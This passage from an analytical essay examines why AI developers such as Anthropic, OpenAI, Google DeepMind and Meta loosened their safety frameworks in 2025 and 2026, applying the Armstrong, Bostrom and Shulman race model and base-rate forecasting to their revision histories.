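The political explanation also fits only some of the dates. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did loosen their frameworks in 2025, after the change of president. But in April 2026, a month after the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws, Google DeepMind and Meta published revisions that tightened more commitments than they loosened.

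### What reasons did the companies give?

Anthropic came closest to naming competition as the cause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor and The Midas Project reported. A member of Anthropic's board said the new policy allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

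Officially, Anthropic gave a broader explanation, blaming the combination of ambiguous test results, an "anti-regulatory political climate" and requirements at the higher levels that were very hard to meet alone. As an example of such requirements, it cited RAND's highest security level, SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND says SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

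This example has little to do with competition. If nobody can build SL5 security, a company without rivals would also have to choose between stopping indefinitely and changing its rule. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It chose instead to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels", which fits the approaching-threshold explanation.

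Anthropic's reasons therefore support four of the five explanations, all except legal exposure. Kaplan's remark matters because it concerns the pledge to pause. A company that only found its security standard impossible to meet could have rewritten the standard and kept the pledge. Karnofsky also argues that hard thresholds put pressure on staff to say a model had not crossed them, which would partly apply even to a company with no rivals.

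OpenAI attributed its 2025 revision to lessons from its own tests, outside experts and "the field". In the same announcement, it introduced its clause on rivals, so it cited competition as a reason for possible future changes but not for the ones it was making. Google DeepMind said it had sharpened its definitions, and Microsoft cited regulation as the reason for its longer interval between reviews.

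A company's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it loosened its framework. Saying "we learned" makes it look thoughtful, while blaming competitors is less flattering but shifts some of the responsibility to them. A company may also have several reasons and publish the one that its staff, customers and regulators will most easily accept.

Developers often gave no reason for loosening a commitment. xAI loosened 43 commitments over four revisions without publishing any explanation, and the other developers left about 60 more loosenings out of their accounts of what changed. Together these are roughly 45% of the loosenings Zhu counted. Stelling and colleagues raise the same problem with the revisions they examined, arguing that without a changelog and a justification, an outsider can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment.

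### Which companies loosened most?

The race to build the most capable model does not seem to be the whole cause. Naver is not among the leaders, so the race should have given it little reason to loosen its commitments, yet it loosened more than twice as many as it tightened. Microsoft also loosened more than twice as many as it tightened, mostly without mentioning rivals. US politics is an unlikely cause in Naver's case, because the company is South Korean.

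Competition can't account for the overall direction of the changes at Meta and Google DeepMind. Both were trying to catch up with or stay level with Anthropic and OpenAI in April 2026, yet both tightened their frameworks more than they loosened them. Competition could still account for some of what they did, such as Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Five developers had not revised their frameworks by the end of July 2026. Of these, Cohere, G42 and Magic are much smaller than the leading developers, and their models may be further from any threshold for dangerous capabilities. Companies may leave a promise alone until it starts to matter, or these three may simply have fewer people to rewrite policies.

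Stelling and colleagues suggest that independent oversight can stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. They found that only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and that seven of the twelve developers scored zero for internal audit. But Anthropic made the two revisions with the most loosenings. Its officer helped approve exceptions, so the post was hardly independent. One company is too few to show whether better oversight would have helped.

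### A mathematical model of an AI race

The usual theory of why competition reduces caution goes back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has four main variables:

- n is the number of teams.
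- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ (the Greek letter mu). A high µ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster.

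Suppose two teams, A and B, compete with µ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If A then lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60% and its expected payoff to about 0.54. When B does the same, their chances are even again, but each team's expected payoff is only 0.45.

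Both teams keep cutting safety until a further cut would lose them as much as it gained. A small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. For A and B, s is 0.5. Each team now expects 0.25, half of what it would have expected if neither had cut safety, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

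The table gives the chance of disaster in other cases, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| The same, but enmity is 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| The same as the first, but µ is 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| The same as the first, but five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

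Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and so does a technology that rewards skill more than risk-taking. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second-best team divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because anything higher would tempt the second team to cut corners and overtake it. A leader that is 0.6 ahead can choose 0.6.

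### Which assumptions fit AI developers?

Caution does take time, as in the model. OpenAI's expanded monitoring, for example, uses computing power. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next AI model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

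The claim that a lead matters also seems right. Anthropic, which Karpf describes as winning the race, delayed training without an incident forcing it to. Lotz reported that the company has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training each model that "advances the frontier" and using that model to improve its successors. Both steps would be harder for a company struggling to keep up.

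Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers today can test each other's models within hours of release, but they still don't know what their rivals have in private. They fall somewhere between the cases in the 2013 model, but they have moved away from the safest one, in which no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities.

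In the model, publishing capabilities can make a race more dangerous, so the shared score that OpenAI proposes for measuring developers' progress could add to the danger. But the model doesn't allow teams to make binding agreements, and a shared score might be worth the danger if it made such an agreement possible.

Other assumptions in the model fit AI development badly. The model's race has one finish and one winner, whereas AI developers repeatedly overtake each other and sell competing systems at the same time. That may change if AI begins to improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes permanent. The model also understates the danger by including only a disaster caused by the winner, when the third-best developer's system could also help someone make a weapon.

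The model may also overstate the danger because it leaves out the ways safety can help a team win. Some customers and researchers prefer a careful company, and this preference drives what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". Enmity also varies between teams. Amodei is willing to coordinate with American rivals but writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so his enmity, e, must be much higher toward a Chinese state project than toward Google DeepMind.

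The model's biggest gap in explaining the history of safety frameworks is that it describes the precautions teams take but not the ones they promise. A team in the model could keep a strict written policy while taking fewer precautions, or drop the policy and stay careful, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The model does predict a "ratchet effect", in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others. Some of the written record fits this pattern. Within seven months, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each added or broadened a clause about rivals. But Google DeepMind later removed its sentence about rivals, which would not have happened under a pure ratchet.

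### A prediction from July 2024

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing companies paying for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. Even a company founded to be careful, they argued, would have to act like any other profit-seeking business to stay among the leaders. They also doubted that public pressure would help, since Meta had published no safety framework at the time and seemed no worse off. The Midas Project cites their essay as evidence that the loosening was foreseeable.

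Hermle and Leicht made this prediction before any of the revisions that Zhu counted. Anthropic loosened its policy three months after the prediction and gave up its general commitment to pause unilaterally after 19 months. But "discarded" was too strong for the frameworks as a whole. The developers left many commitments unchanged, and none of the twelve appears to have abandoned its framework entirely. The prediction is also hard to prove wrong, because Hermle and Leicht gave no date or probability, and almost any loosened rule was inconvenient to somebody.

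Their reason is less well supported than their conclusion. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November 2026, the day it announced its training delay and eleven days after it went public. If investors punished caution, the shares should have fallen. Investors may have been reacting to something else, or may have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic had a comfortable lead, and one day's trading is weak evidence of the pressure a company faces in private. Still, the rise would be surprising if shareholders refused to tolerate any delay.

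Amodei says that caution has lost Anthropic sales. In October he listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. He wrote that by holding Mythos back "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. He was a chief executive defending his own company in an argument with a critic. If he is right, investors accepted a fair amount of caution, as long as Anthropic could decide how much in each case.

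That suggests a narrower prediction that fits the record better, namely that companies will give up promises that take away their choice, even if they still choose carefully.

### What could a forecaster take from the record?

In 2023, people could only guess how long a new safety framework would last, but now we can learn from four large developers.

| Developer | First framework | Major loosening | Months between | With a different definition |
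|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | February 2026 | 29 | 13, if the October 2024 revision counts |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | 16 | No earlier revision |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 9, if the sentence about rivals counts |
| Meta | February 2025 | April 2026 | 14 | Under 2, if the file replaced in March 2025 counts |

The median time to loosening is 16 months, or 15 if Anthropic's first revision counts as a loosening. The choice matters much more for how Anthropic, the company best known for safety, compares with the other three. Counting the revision makes Anthropic the first to loosen and the quickest, at 13 months. Otherwise, it kept its promises for 29 months, almost twice as long as the others.

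The two figures differ because they depend on what counts as "major". Anthropic's 2024 revision loosened more commitments than any other company's revision, but kept a narrower promise to stop training certain models. The 29-month figure is more useful for forecasting whether a company will still have any commitment to stop, and the 13-month figure for forecasting how long the original text will stay in force.

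Meta's figure is the most doubtful. Its April 2026 revision loosened a prominent rule about release but tightened more existing commitments than it loosened. If a loosening counts as major only when it weakens the framework overall, Meta had not made one by July 2026, and its interval is at least 17 months.

The table also leaves out developers that never loosened anything, which makes loosening look more certain than it is. A better starting point is the share of all twelve developers that, within 17 months of their first framework, published a revision that loosened more existing commitments than it tightened. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did, which gives a base rate of five in twelve, or 42%. Naver took about two years. Among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the rate is four in five, or 80%. The estimate for a new framework therefore depends heavily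 on whether its developer is more like Cohere or OpenAI.

Part of the interval reflects how often companies revise their documents. A framework can't loosen on paper until its developer publishes a new version, and several developers had planned to review theirs about once a year. The three intervals of 14 to 16 months may be due as much to review schedules as to competition.

The companies are also not independent cases. They hire from the same pool of people, face the same laws and read each other's policies. OpenAI based part of its framework on Meta's, and Anthropic's decision in 2026 rested on what it thought its rivals would do.

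If every pair of companies has a correlation of r, n companies carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With four companies and a correlation of 0.5, that is 4/2.5, or 1.6 independent companies. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but a forecaster should treat the four intervals as closer to two observations than four, and make the range around 16 months wide.

### What evidence would separate the explanations?

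Researchers could test competition now by sorting the loosened rules by how much of a burden they put on developers. A promise to pause or to wait for outside testers can delay a company by weeks. But developers also loosened rules that took little effort to follow. Google DeepMind removed the names of the councils that approve a model, and OpenAI dropped a monthly report to its board. If competition is the main cause, developers should have loosened burdensome rules far more often than easy ones. Zhu has published the full list of commitments with the codes for each, but nobody seems to have added an estimate of the burden. Whoever does so would need to work without looking at which rules had changed.

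Internal drafts would help show when the changes were proposed. Competition is the more likely cause if Anthropic's staff proposed ending the pause pledge because of a rival's release, while learning is more likely if they proposed it after struggling to write the ASL-4 standard. Litigation or an official inquiry might make such drafts public, or a company could publish them itself.

A law that slowed every American developer equally, such as the compulsory waiting period Amodei wants, would be a stronger test of whether competition caused the loosening. A company that paused would then lose less ground to its American rivals. Some developers should therefore be willing to restore their old pledges if competition had made them too hard to keep, but not if the pledges were simply badly designed.

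Political changes may provide a test sooner. The White House has published an Accord on Super Intelligence that, according to Amodei, recommends steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, and the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. If politics drove the loosening, American developers should tighten their frameworks in the next revisions, and Naver's should change less. OpenAI's rewritten framework may be the first evidence, but a stricter text could also be a response to the company's two containment failures.
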